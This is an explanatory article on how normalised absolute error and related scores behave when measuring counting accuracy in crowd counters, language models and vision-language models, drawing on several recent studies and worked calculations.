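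Farazi and colleagues also report separately on the 35 empty scenes in the NWPU-Crowd validation set, which they use for testing because the official test answers are secret. Without the extra count, the multimodal model answered exactly 0 for 33 of these scenes. P2PNet did so for 3 and STEERER for 4. They suggest that the multimodal model recognises that a scene contains no people, while the specialised counters falsely detect traces of people in textured backgrounds.

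The two specialised systems, STEERER and P2PNet, were off by an average of 10.7 and 209 people respectively in the empty scenes, and P2PNet's worst answer was 2,334. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to P2PNet, because Farazi and colleagues used a version trained only on a dataset in which every photograph shows at least 33 people, while the multimodal model had trained on NWPU-Crowd, which includes empty scenes. On the official NWPU-Crowd test, P2PNet's average error on empty scenes was 35.

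On the 500 validation images, the empty scenes contribute about 15 people to P2PNet's MAE of 107. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues set for NWPU-Crowd, these scenes would contribute nothing to P2PNet's NAE, and the multimodal model's 33 correct answers of zero would not count towards its NAE.

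## Letters and words: the Padova study of five language models

Hou and colleagues, at the University of Padova, tested language models on counting rows of identical words in a study they posted in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. The models do not have to find the words first, as a crowd counter has to find the people in a photograph, so a wrong total is more likely to be a failure of counting itself. The researchers used NAE to compare four ways of prompting the models. Some answers were wildly wrong, and two of the five main models sometimes had a worse mean NAE than a program that always gives the same number.

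### Tasks and prompts

The five main models are OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A typical naming question is how many times "table" appears in a string that repeats it, and a typical production request is "Write the letter A 10 times". The targets are multiples of 10 from 10 to 100. In the main experiment, each sequence repeats a single letter or a single five-letter word.

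Language models read and write text in chunks called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Hou and colleagues chose words that are a single token for every model they tested, so a list of 40 words is also 40 tokens. With letters the two counts can differ, because a model may treat "M", "MM" or "MMMM" as one token. The models were generally more accurate with words than with letters, which fits earlier findings that tokens affect counting.

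Each prompt told the model that it was the subject of a psychometric experiment and should be as accurate as it could. The prompts differed in what they said about counting:

| Condition | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Count carefully, using numbers, markers or other symbols to keep track |
| Spontaneous | No instruction about counting |
| Mental | Counting "in your mind" is allowed, but visible markers are not |
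| Forbid | No counting and no markers |

The last condition imitates experiments in which psychologists prevent people from counting in order to study their estimates.

Telling the models to count helped greatly in production. On valid trials, GPT-5 and Gemini then made no errors, Llama 70B made one, GPT-4.1 made three and QwQ made 57. QwQ counted in the reasoning before its answer, but made mistakes when it copied the items into the answer without counting them again. When the prompt did not mention counting, the models hardly ever counted. Hou and colleagues found only one production trial, by Gemini, in which a model counted systematically without being told to.

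Naming was harder, even with the instruction to count. A model that copies out the list to count it can make mistakes in both the copying and the counting. In one trial, GPT-4.1 miscopied a string of u's, then correctly counted its faulty copy and answered 32. In another, it copied 70 repetitions of "storm" correctly but tallied only 60 of them. It then stated that there were seven lines of ten and gave the correct answer, 70.

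In 30 trials, GPT-5 also had to write code to count the letters or words in a string. Only 11 of the programs could handle both strings of letters and strings of words, and 10 of those 11 were perfectly accurate.

In a master's thesis at the same university, *Probing the Sequential Enumeration Skills of Large Language Models*, Daibasoglu (2025) had similarly concluded that commercial models were more consistent than open ones but that none counted systematically.

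### Invalid trials and runaway outputs

Hou and colleagues report exact-match accuracy and MAE in their main results and use NAE for their statistical tests. For accuracy, they count an invalid trial as wrong. A trial is invalid if the model, given up to ten attempts, never puts an answer between the required markers.

The production task has an extra rule for runaway outputs, in which a model repeats the item far past the requested number. Hou and colleagues limited output to 1,024 tokens for words and 512 for letters. When a model reached the limit, they halved the limit and tried again, down to a minimum of 512 tokens. They treated a trial as invalid if three attempts in a row reached the 512-token limit.

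A model that failed to stop on its first attempt but stopped properly on its second still got a valid score, and the results don't show how often this happened. All trials with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were valid, compared with 98.3% for Gemini, 93.3% for Llama 70B and 87.5% for QwQ. QwQ's overall accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 87.5%.

A runaway output that does stop can still be very long. For MAE, Hou and colleagues reduce any error above 512 to 512, to prevent "bias toward low-count performance". They do not mention this cap when they define NAE. Applying it to NAE would limit the largest errors but would not remove the bias, because an overrun of the same size would still give an NAE ten times as high at target 10 as at target 100.

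| Target | NAE of 512 extra items | Amount added to the mean NAE of 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.2 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.05 |

Under MAE, the same output adds 5.12 items to the average of 100 trials, whatever the target.

### The NAE results

The table gives the mean NAE for each model and condition, followed by the spread of the individual scores.

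| Condition | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.66 | 0.21 ± 0.71 | 1.38 ± 3.33 |
| Spontaneous | 0.05 ± 0.08 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.53 | 0.69 ± 1.24 | 1.71 ± 3.31 |
| Mental | 0.05 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.58 | 1.03 ± 1.58 | 0.90 ± 2.31 |
| Forbid | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.17 ± 0.90 | 1.32 ± 1.91 | 0.79 ± 2.07 |

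Judged by the table alone, GPT-4.1 ranks first, with a lower mean NAE than GPT-5 in every condition except forbid. Hou and colleagues instead rank GPT-5 first and GPT-4.1 second, because GPT-5 made no errors when told to count while producing words. That result covers only one task with one kind of item in one condition, and Gemini also made no errors there on its valid trials.

GPT-5's mean NAE of 0.05 in the explicit condition must come from naming errors, because it made no errors in production and all its trials were valid. If the table averages equal numbers of naming and production trials, GPT-5's naming answers were off by about 10% on average.

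Of the two open models, Llama 70B does better than QwQ in the explicit and spontaneous conditions and worse in the other two. Llama's mean NAE rises from 0.21 when it has to count to 1.32 when it is not allowed to, while QwQ has its lowest NAE, 0.79, when it is not allowed to count.

Accuracy generally falls for every model when the prompt stops requiring visible counting. But the commercial models' answers stay fairly close to the target, so their MAE remains low and GPT-5's mean NAE barely changes. For these models, the instruction to count mainly turns near misses into exact answers, which greatly improves accuracy but has little effect on NAE.

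### A test that ranks the top three in reverse

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave credit only for exact answers. They showed models strings of identical letters, starting with one letter and adding one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The capacity was 119 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 101 for GPT-5, 54 for GPT-4.1 and 27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

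For the first three models, this order is the reverse of the mean NAE order in the explicit, spontaneous and mental conditions. A model that is often out by one or two on long lists has a low capacity but also a low NAE. Another model that is usually exact but occasionally gives an answer that is far off can have a high capacity and a worse mean NAE.

The scoring rule is unlikely to explain everything, because the tests also differ in other ways. Dai and Fan used only naming and separated the letters with commas. When they used spaces instead, GPT-4.1's capacity fell from 55 to 39 and Llama's from 28 to 11. They found that two runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is too small to mean much.

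Newer models don't all do better. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, far beyond the longest list in the Padova study, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was about 95. The highest capacity among the 205 models Dai and Fan tested was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on.

### What the spreads reveal

In several cells of the NAE table, the number after the ± sign is much larger than the mean. Hou and colleagues do not label this number, but its size is consistent with a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores lie from their average. The most extreme case is Gemini's 0.07 ± 0.66 in the explicit condition. NAE can't fall below 0, so a spread that large requires some very large errors.

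A short calculation shows how large. Let M be the largest NAE in a set of trials. Each score x is at most M, so x² is at most M × x, and the average of the squared scores is at most M times the mean. That average also equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared mean. Therefore

M ≥ (SD² + mean²) / mean

For Gemini this gives (0.66² + 0.07²) / 0.07, or about 6.3, so at least one of its answers was about seven times the target or more. If one trial in 90 had an NAE of 6.3 and all the others were perfect, the mean and spread would match the table. Many small errors and a few larger than 6.3 would also fit. By contrast, GPT-5's 0.05 ± 0.10 doesn't require any error above 0.25.

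By the same calculation, QwQ's largest NAE in the explicit condition was at least 9.4. None of these lower bounds is near 51.2, the highest NAE possible with the cap, so the table is compatible with either capped or uncapped NAE. Without a cap, one word-production answer at target 10 could score well above 51.2, since the output limit allowed nearly a thousand words.

Gemini made no errors in valid production trials in the explicit condition, so runaway outputs in those trials can't explain its huge errors. The errors must come from naming, unless the average somehow includes invalid trials. A model can also run on while counting a list. Dai and Fan examined the written reasoning behind 697 wrong answers and classified 96 as cases where the model's numbering continued past the end of the list. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string. In another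 125 cases, the numbering stopped at a round number. Something similar may have happened to Gemini in the Padova study.

In the Padova study, the median error would show whether Gemini's typical answer was exact or slightly wrong, which the mean of 0.07 doesn't reveal. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports a median for text-to-speech systems, which sometimes say a repeated word the wrong number of times. It gives the share of recordings that were exactly correct and the median relative error, which a few very large overcounts would hardly change. With six or more repetitions, the systems were exactly right 18.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for texts of the same length without the repetition. The relative error keeps its sign, so it shows that undercounting was the main problem.

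### Testing the prompts with ranks

Hou and colleagues tested whether the four prompts led to different errors. Many standard tests compare means and assume roughly bell-shaped data. Their data did not have that shape, so they used tests based on ranks.

The Friedman test ranks matched trials, one from each condition, from the smallest error to the largest. It then checks whether some conditions get low ranks more often than they would by chance. Suppose the four NAE scores in one set are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their mean is 0.15. If a runaway output changes the last score to 51.2, the mean rises to about 12.9 but the ranks stay the same.

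In the test, the differences between the prompts were significant for all five models. Hou and colleagues measured how strong these differences were with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the conditions show no consistent order and 1 when they fall in the same order in every set of trials.

| Model | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 |
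| GPT-5 | 0.02 |

With enough data, even a very weak effect is statistically significant. By the usual approximation, a W of 0.02 passes the 5% threshold with about 130 sets of matched trials.

QwQ's mean NAE in the spontaneous condition is more than twice that in the forbid condition (1.71 against 0.79), but its W of 0.03 indicates that the prompts had little consistent effect from trial to trial. A few very large errors probably account for much of the difference, so the means should be treated with caution. Hou and colleagues conclude that QwQ benefited from not counting explicitly, which the means support but the ranks support only weakly.

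The Padova researchers compared the conditions two at a time with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the errors from both conditions together and checks whether one condition tends to have lower ranks. Four conditions make six pairs, and running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by six, giving 0.83%. Explicit counting was significantly better than each of the other conditions for GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama 70B. However, the Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of trials as unrelated. If the trials are matched, as the Friedman test assumes, a test for matched pairs would be more suitable.

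Hou and colleagues describe a Friedman test on absolute errors in one place and on NAE in another. Both would give the same result if the matched trials have the same target, because dividing four errors by the same number does not change their order.

The Mann-Whitney test ranks errors from different targets against one another, so the choice between NAE and absolute error matters for this test. A miss of 2 at target 10 is worse than a miss of 10 at target 100 by NAE, but better by absolute error.

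### Comparing the models with constant answers

Ranks can show that one prompt works better than another, but not whether a model does well at all. A constant-answer baseline, the score of a program that always gives the same number, helps with this. These are the scores on the Padova targets, assuming equally many trials at each:

| Strategy | Exact-match accuracy | MAE | Mean NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
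| Always 0 | 0% | 55 | 1.00 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 45 | 0.71 |
| Always 20 | 10% | 37 | 0.61 |
| Always 30 | 10% | 31 | 0.62 |
| Always 55 | 0% | 25 | 0.90 |
| Always 100 | 10% | 45 | 1.93 |
| A random target from the grid | 10% | 33 | 1.06 |

Always answering 55, the average target, ties with always answering 50 for the lowest mean absolute error. However, half of the mean normalised absolute error from always answering 55 comes from the target of 10, where that answer is 450% too high.

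Seven of the 20 scores in the NAE table are worse than 0.61, the score for always answering 20. These are QwQ's scores in all four conditions and Llama 70B's in the spontaneous, mental and forbid conditions. QwQ in the explicit and spontaneous conditions and Llama in the mental and forbid conditions also score worse than 1, the score for always answering 0. The worst score for any commercial model is 0.17.

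A model can have a worse MAE than a constant answer and still be right more often. In a comparison of three sizes of Llama, Hou and colleagues report an accuracy of about 24% and an MAE of about 70 for the 70B model. Its accuracy is more than twice the best possible with a constant answer, but its MAE is nearly three times that of always answering 55. Very large errors can produce this combination. If one answer in 20 reached the cap of 512 and the other 19 were perfect, the accuracy would be 95% and the MAE would be 25.6, slightly worse than for the constant 55.

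Llama's high NAE comes mostly from production. In naming, Llama tends to undercount, and an undercount can't have an NAE above 1. If its NAE of 1.32 in the forbid condition is an average over equal numbers of naming and production trials, and the naming errors are all undercounts, then the average NAE in production is at least 1.64. An average that high means Llama often wrote far more items than it was asked for.

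Llama's MAE of 70 is hard to reconcile with its NAE. Each absolute error equals the NAE multiplied by the target, so dividing the MAE by the mean NAE gives an average target weighted by NAE. The four means in Llama's NAE column average about 0.81, which puts that weighted average at about 86. If both figures cover the same trials, nearly all of the large NAEs must have been at the highest targets.

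Invalid trials are another possible explanation. Hou and colleagues do not say how they treated these trials in either average. Invalid trials made up 6.7% of Llama's total. If each counted as an error of 512 in the MAE but was left out of the NAE, together they would account for about 34 of the 70.

High exact-match accuracy is much harder to get with a constant answer. A program that always answers 20 gets 10% here only because there are ten targets. Dai and Fan asked about every length in turn, so the same program would be right only once in a scan.

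### No target below 10

The smallest target in the Padova study is 10, so the study never meets the counts at which NAE is most sensitive.

Adding a target of 1 to the ten existing ones would change the baselines a great deal. A program that always answers 20 would have an NAE of 19 on the new item, and its mean NAE would rise from 0.61 to 2.29, while its MAE would fall slightly, from 37 to about 35. The best constant answer for mean NAE would drop from 20 to 1, which would score 0.88. A runaway output with 512 extra items would have an NAE of 512 at the new target, ten times the highest NAE the same overrun can produce on the existing targets.

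## Number sense: whether errors grow in proportion to the count

Dividing the error by the count makes errors on short and long lists comparable only if typical errors grow in proportion to the count. Psychologists have found that pattern in people who estimate a number without counting, but when people count aloud, their errors grow more slowly. Many language models show a third pattern, in which they are exact up to some length and then fail.

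### Estimating without counting

According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 will barely tell 100 from 120. When a person estimates each quantity repeatedly, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of their answers divided by the average) also stays the same as the quantity grows.

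In *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999) asked adults to press a key a given number of times, too quickly to count the presses, and to estimate the number of flashes in a rapid, irregular sequence. In both tasks, the average answer and the spread of the answers were proportional to the target. In *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, Cordes, Gelman and colleagues prevented counting by having people say "the" at every key press. The coefficient of variation was constant for large targets and also for targets up to 4 or 5, the range in which people can usually recognise the number of objects at a glance.

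If the average answer is right, a constant coefficient of variation means a constant NAE. For bell-shaped errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.2 gives a mean NAE of 0.16 at any target. Very small targets are an exception because answers have to be whole numbers. If the same estimator rounds its answers, its mean NAE is still 0.16 at a target of 10 and 0.15 at 4, but it drops to 0.11 at 2 and 0.01 at 1. A near-perfect score on single objects is therefore weak evidence that a model can count.

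### Counting aloud

People who count with number words err differently, by skipping an item or counting it twice. *Human nonverbal discrimination of relative and absolute number* describes these slips as equally likely at each item, so the spread of the answers grows with the square root of the target.

Suppose a person counting y items has a 2% chance of a slip on each one, and skips and double counts are equally common. Each slip moves the total up or down by 1, and because the slips are independent, their variances add up. The standard deviation of the total is √(0.02 × y), which is about 0.45 for 10 items and 4.5 for 1,000. As a share of y, the typical error falls tenfold, from 4.5% to 0.45%, even though the chance of a slip on each item stays the same.

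The mean NAE falls less, from about 0.018 to 0.0035. With 10 items, 82% of attempts contain no slip, and the standard deviation weights the few attempts with slips more heavily than the mean does. As long as slips are rare, the mean NAE stays close to the slip rate of 0.02. It falls with the square root of the count only when lists are long enough for several slips to occur and partly cancel out.

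If every slip skips an item, the slips don't cancel each other out, so the expected undercount is 2% of the list at every length. The mean NAE is 0.02 for 10 items and for 1,000.

Skips outnumber double counts in at least one model. *Give the Model a Finger* let models place numbered tags on the objects in a picture, so the researchers could check each tag against the true positions. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left out 38.1 objects per 100, tagged 4.4 twice and placed 24.8 tags where there was no object. The extra tags made up for most of the omissions, but the total was still about 9 short per 100. A shortfall like this grows in proportion to the count, even if the slips are independent.

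### The power of the count

All these cases fit one formula. If the typical error grows as the target raised to some power a, then

MAE = k × y^a

NAE = k × y^(a − 1)

where k is a constant that reflects how good the model is. The table starts each pattern from an error of 1 at a target of 10.

| Growth of the error | a | NAE at 10 | NAE at 100 | NAE at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
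| Square root, as with independent slips that cancel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Proportional, as in Weber's law | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faster than proportional | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |

To estimate a from test results, compare the MAE at two targets:

a = log(MAE₂ / MAE₁) / log(y₂ / y₁)

Suppose the MAE grows in proportion to y^a, where y is the target count. If the MAE rises from 0.5 at a target of 10 to 2 at a target of 160, it has grown fourfold while the target grew sixteenfold, so a is 0.5. Dividing each error by √y would then give both targets the same normalised error, whereas dividing by y makes the shorter list look four times as hard. In general the right divisor is y^a, but a can differ between models, so no single divisor will make errors comparable across counts for all of them.

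### Do language models follow Weber's law?

Jon-Paul Cacioli looked for Weber's law in two studies of how language models handle written numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found it in Llama but not clearly in Mistral. In the main numerical task, Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between numbers, as Weber's law predicts, whereas Mistral's accuracy was better predicted by the absolute difference.

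Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much a model's internal representation of a number varies from one sentence to another. The study used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, five sentences and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An exponent of 1 would mean that the variation grew in proportion to the number. Along the direction that encodes size, the exponent was about −0.19 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the variation shrank slightly as the numbers got larger. The exponent was also negative for the other two models.

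The models' answers might still roughly follow Weber's law. Cacioli also found that the models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so that equal distances stand for equal ratios. On such a scale, constant noise produces errors in proportion to the number, as *Human nonverbal discrimination of relative and absolute number* points out for people. An exponent of −0.19 would then mean that relative errors shrink slowly as the numbers grow. The numbers were also written out in the sentences, so the study gives little evidence about what happens when a model has to count items itself.

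### NumerosityVLM and its twelve answers

Fu and colleagues justify using NAE in *NumerosityVLM* with Weber's law. They argue that people's judgements of number depend on ratios, so a score should allow larger misses for larger counts. Such a score is reasonable for comparing a model with a person who is estimating, but the argument does not establish that the model's own errors grow in proportion to the count.

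Fu and colleagues' test has 10,800 computer-generated images of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background. Each shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects. The images come in six versions. One is a baseline, one keeps the total area of the objects fixed, and one keeps them within a boundary of fixed length. The other three remove texture, then shape, then colour, until only grey dots are left. The researchers can use these versions to check whether a model responds to the number of objects or to something that usually goes with it, such as the total area they cover.

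They tested seven open models. Four did fairly well, with between 71.3% and 84.0% of answers exactly right, and three did badly, with between 15.6% and 27.2%. For the four stronger models, the results by range were:

| Number of objects | Exact-match accuracy | Mean NAE, all answers | Mean NAE, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 94.9% | 0.02 | about 0.40 |
| 5 to 20 | 85.6% | 0.04 | about 0.28 |
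| 20 to 100 | 52.2% | 0.17 | about 0.36 |

The last column is the third column divided by the share of wrong answers. Because 0.02 is rounded, the true value in the first row could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.5.

Across all answers, NAE rises with the count. From the lowest range to the highest, the typical count grows about 25-fold and NAE about eightfold, so the exponent a is roughly 1.7. The models' errors therefore grow faster than the count, mainly because the models are nearly always exact on a handful of objects but wrong about half the time on large groups.

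The design of the test probably explains why NAE looks fairly flat over wrong answers only, as Weber's law would predict. The scores come from a multiple-choice version of the question. Fu and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 8.34%, or one in twelve, so the options were presumably the twelve counts themselves. Above 4, these counts are spaced by roughly equal ratios. The option nearest to 46, for example, is 29, and choosing it gives an NAE of 0.37. For every target from 11 to 74, the smallest possible error has an NAE between 0.35 and 0.39. The four stronger models averaged between 0.31 and 0.36 over their wrong answers, about what they would get from always picking a neighbouring option.

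The answer options also affect the direction of the errors. Fu and colleagues report that all the models underestimate counts above 50, but at 100 no higher option is available, so every mistake there must be an undercount.

### Averaging over wrong answers only

Fu and colleagues average NAE over wrong answers only, which separates the size of errors from their frequency but makes models look bad at small counts. A miss by one at a target of y has an NAE of 1/y, so the average can't fall below 0.5 at a target of 2. A model that miscounts one pair in a thousand, always by one, scores 0.5 on pairs, while a model that is off by 10 on every group of 100 scores 0.1 on those groups.

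The mean NAE over wrong answers can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model counts ten groups of 20 objects and is out by 1 on nine of them and by 10 on the last. All ten answers are wrong, so the mean NAE is 0.095 over both wrong answers and all answers. If the model then gets the nine near misses exactly right, the mean over all answers falls to 0.05, but the mean over wrong answers rises to 0.5.

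*NumerosityVLM* shows a similar pattern. When the dots were grey instead of coloured, the stronger models' accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.9%, but their NAE over wrong answers also rose, from 0.32 to 0.35. Their NAE over all answers fell slightly, from about 0.071 to 0.067.

Averaging NAE over wrong answers only can also hide differences between models. Qwen3VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision have almost the same NAE over wrong answers, 0.31 and 0.35, but LLaVA-OneVision is wrong nearly twice as often. Over all answers, its NAE is about twice as high, at 0.10 compared with 0.05. For the three weak models, the mean over all answers is between about 1.4 and 2.4, which is higher than the 0.78 a program would score by always choosing "1".

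### Exact up to a point

When answers are free-form, models differ widely in how high they can count exactly. *Give the Model a Finger* tested nine models on images of black dots on a white background and found the largest number of dots up to which each model's exact-match accuracy stayed at 80% or more. This limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, between 6 and 7 for five other models, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Beyond its limit, every model mostly undercounted.

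Photographs are harder. On scenes with 61 to 80 objects, even the strongest models were exactly right only about 20% of the time.

In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash both counted and estimated when asked to reason step by step about 30 arrays of 80 to 200 dots. In 6 replies it tallied the dots row by row, and all 6 were exact. In the other 24 it divided the picture into regions, estimated each one and added up the estimates. Only 8 of these were exact, and the 24 totals fell short by 7.2 dots on average. A single curve of error against count would mix the two methods, and its shape would depend on how often the model used each.

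### Stable Counting Capacity

Strings of identical letters can produce a sharper break. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the first version of their study, released in May 2026, defined a measure called Stable Counting Capacity. The test works like a ladder:

1. Start with a length L of 32 and generate 16 strings, each with a random number of items between 80% and 120% of L.
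2. Average the model's absolute errors on the 16 strings and divide by L.
3. If the result is below 0.05, the model passes and moves on to a longer L.
4. If it fails, search between the longest length passed and the shortest length failed.

Because the lengths vary, a model can't pass by recognising the approximate size of the string. In *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, the supplement to that version, Dai and Fan calculate that the best constant guess has an average relative error of about 10%, twice the permitted level, and about a 0.025% chance of passing.

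Of the 126 model variants tested, 30 failed at the first length. The median capacity was 44, and only eight variants exceeded 500. Past the limit, answers often jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items, then kept answering 60 and later 100.

The 5% rule is itself a normalised error, and it becomes more lenient as strings get longer. At 2,000 items, a model can be out by almost 100 on average and still pass. The revised version of the study instead uses the exact-match limit described earlier, which, Dai and Fan argue, gives no credit for knowing only the approximate size. The capacities changed a great deal:

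| Model | Limit under the 5% rule | Limit under exact matching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580 without reasoning, 627 with |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 without reasoning, 174 with |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 27 |

Other parts of the procedure also changed, so the new rule may not explain all of the difference. Still, the figures for Claude Opus 4 suggest that from about 600 to about 2,000 items it was usually wrong but within 5% on average, which looks more like estimation than collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead had a lower limit under the more lenient rule. A few huge errors could cause this, since one answer that is off by 80% of L fails the whole set even if the other 15 are exact.

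The revised study finds a sharp drop in accuracy for most models. Across the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range of counts about a tenth of the model's capacity. For GPT-5.4, this range was 11 items.

Neither MAE nor NAE describes such a breakdown well. Take a hypothetical model that is exact up to 320 items and answers 500 to everything longer:

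| Target count | Answer | Absolute error | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 330 | 500 | 170 | 0.52 |
| 400 | 500 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 500 | 200 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |

Both measures fall to zero at 500, although the model has long since lost count. No value of a fits these errors.

Real models also make errors of a constant size. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and in 32 of them its answer was exactly 100 too low. An error of 100 gives an NAE of 0.25 at 400 items and 0.20 at 500, so the model seems to improve as the strings get longer.

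Researchers don't yet agree on what happens inside a model when counting fails. Dai and Fan first reported that an internal signal of the count disappears, but in the revised version of their study they found that a weaker signal survives in the early layers. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models of about 30 billion parameters and could still recover the count from the models' internal activity when the answer was wrong. The representations of neighbouring counts were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low ones. This crowding could explain why a model confuses a number with its neighbours, but not why it jumps to 500.

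If a model counts accurately up to a limit and then suddenly fails, its mean NAE depends mostly on how many of the targets are above that limit. For example, with targets in steps of ten, a model that is exact up to 50 and off by half the target above that has a mean NAE of 0 on targets from 10 to 50, 0.25 on targets from 10 to 100 and 0.45 on targets from 10 to 500. The Padova study's targets fall on both sides of the limits that Dai and Fan found for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, though the study used different strings and prompts. Exact-match accuracy at each length would show where the limit is.

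## One token in a random sequence: dividing by the expected count

Researchers choose the target count when a list repeats a single item, as in the tests by Hou and colleagues and by Dai and Fan, but in a random sequence the count depends partly on chance. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) draw n tokens at random from m different symbols and ask how often one of those symbols occurs. In 4, 7, 2, 4, for example, the 4 occurs twice.

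If n stays the same while m grows, each symbol appears fewer times on average, and MAE falls even if the model has not improved. Yehudai and colleagues deal with this by dividing the error by the average count that the test's design implies.

### Why the number of symbols might matter

Yehudai and colleagues vary m because of a theory about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of d numbers, called its embedding. If d is at least m, each symbol can have its own position in the list, with a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else. With three symbols, a could be (1, 0, 0), b (0, 1, 0) and c (0, 0, 1). Adding up the embeddings in the sequence a, b, a, a, c then gives (3, 1, 1), the count of each symbol.

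When there are more symbols than embedding dimensions, some embeddings must overlap, so each occurrence of one symbol changes the apparent count of another. Yehudai and colleagues prove that with d dimensions and at least 2d symbols, some pair overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1), which is about 0.13 for d = 32. If a sequence of 50 tokens contains 25 of each symbol in that pair, the apparent count of each is off by at least 3.

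A transformer can also count without separate positions. It can spread its attention equally over the y copies of the symbol, so that each gets a weight of 1/y, and then convert 1/y back into y. But the number of neurons needed for the conversion grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. To tell 49 copies from 50, for example, the network has to distinguish a weight of 0.0204 from one of 0.0200.

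Yehudai and colleagues conclude that counting becomes practically unlearnable once m exceeds d. An independent study, *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024), suggests that the limit is less strict. Small transformers trained to count every item in a sequence used two different mechanisms, and embeddings that overlapped only slightly were often good enough for counting.

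### How MAE falls without any gain in skill

In the current version of the test, the program that builds each sequence picks the queried symbol at random and makes sure it appears at least once. Every other token matches it with probability 1/m. In a sequence of 50 tokens, the average count is about 4.1 with 16 symbols and about 1.1 with 512. With 512 symbols, roughly 91% of sequences contain the queried symbol exactly once.

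A program that always answers with the average count, without looking at the sequence, has an MAE of 1.40 with 16 symbols and 0.18 with 512. Its MAE improves almost eightfold even though it never counts anything.

The first version of the study, from 2024, avoided the problem by making the sequences longer as m grew. It set n to 10m, with m between 5 and 150, to keep the average count at 10. In the small transformers' test the true average was nearly 11, because the queried token was itself part of the sequence and always counted once. This did not matter, because the average hardly changed with m. But length and number of symbols increase together in this design, so a failure at high m could be due to either. For a test of Google's Gemini 1.5, Yehudai and colleagues therefore added sequences of the same lengths with only two different tokens and the same expected count. Gemini's average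 error was lower on these, so length alone could not explain its mistakes.

### One denominator for each condition

The current version keeps the length fixed and changes the score instead:

expected-count normalised error = |ŷ − y| / (expected count for that n and m)

Yehudai and colleagues call the average of this score the Normalized Mean Absolute Error (NMAE). Items with the same n and m have the same denominator, so their NMAE is their MAE divided by that denominator.

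The expected count is never zero, even if some of the true counts are. This would matter a great deal if the queried symbol could be absent from the sequence. With 50 tokens and 512 symbols, about 91% of the true counts would then be 0, and ordinary NAE would be undefined for them.

Because the denominator is shared, an error of one also scores the same whatever the item's true count. Yehudai and colleagues describe a sequence of 20 tokens for which Google's Gemma 2 2B answered 7 when the true count was 6. If the tokens were drawn from eight symbols, the expected count is 3.5 and the error scores 0.29. Answering 2 for a true count of 1 in the same condition would also score 0.29. Under ordinary NAE, the first error scores 0.17 and the second scores 1.

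Pooled NAE is similar but divides by the average of the observed counts. In a small test, this average can differ from the expected count. With ten sequences of 30 tokens drawn from eight symbols, it would typically be about 12% too high or too low.

Dividing by the expected count does not change how models rank within one condition, but it can change comparisons across conditions, including averages over several conditions. Suppose model A has an MAE of 1.0 with 16 symbols and 0.1 with 512, while model B has 0.8 and 0.2. B has the lower average MAE, at 0.50 compared with 0.55. Dividing each error by the expected count gives A the lower average, at 0.17 compared with 0.19.

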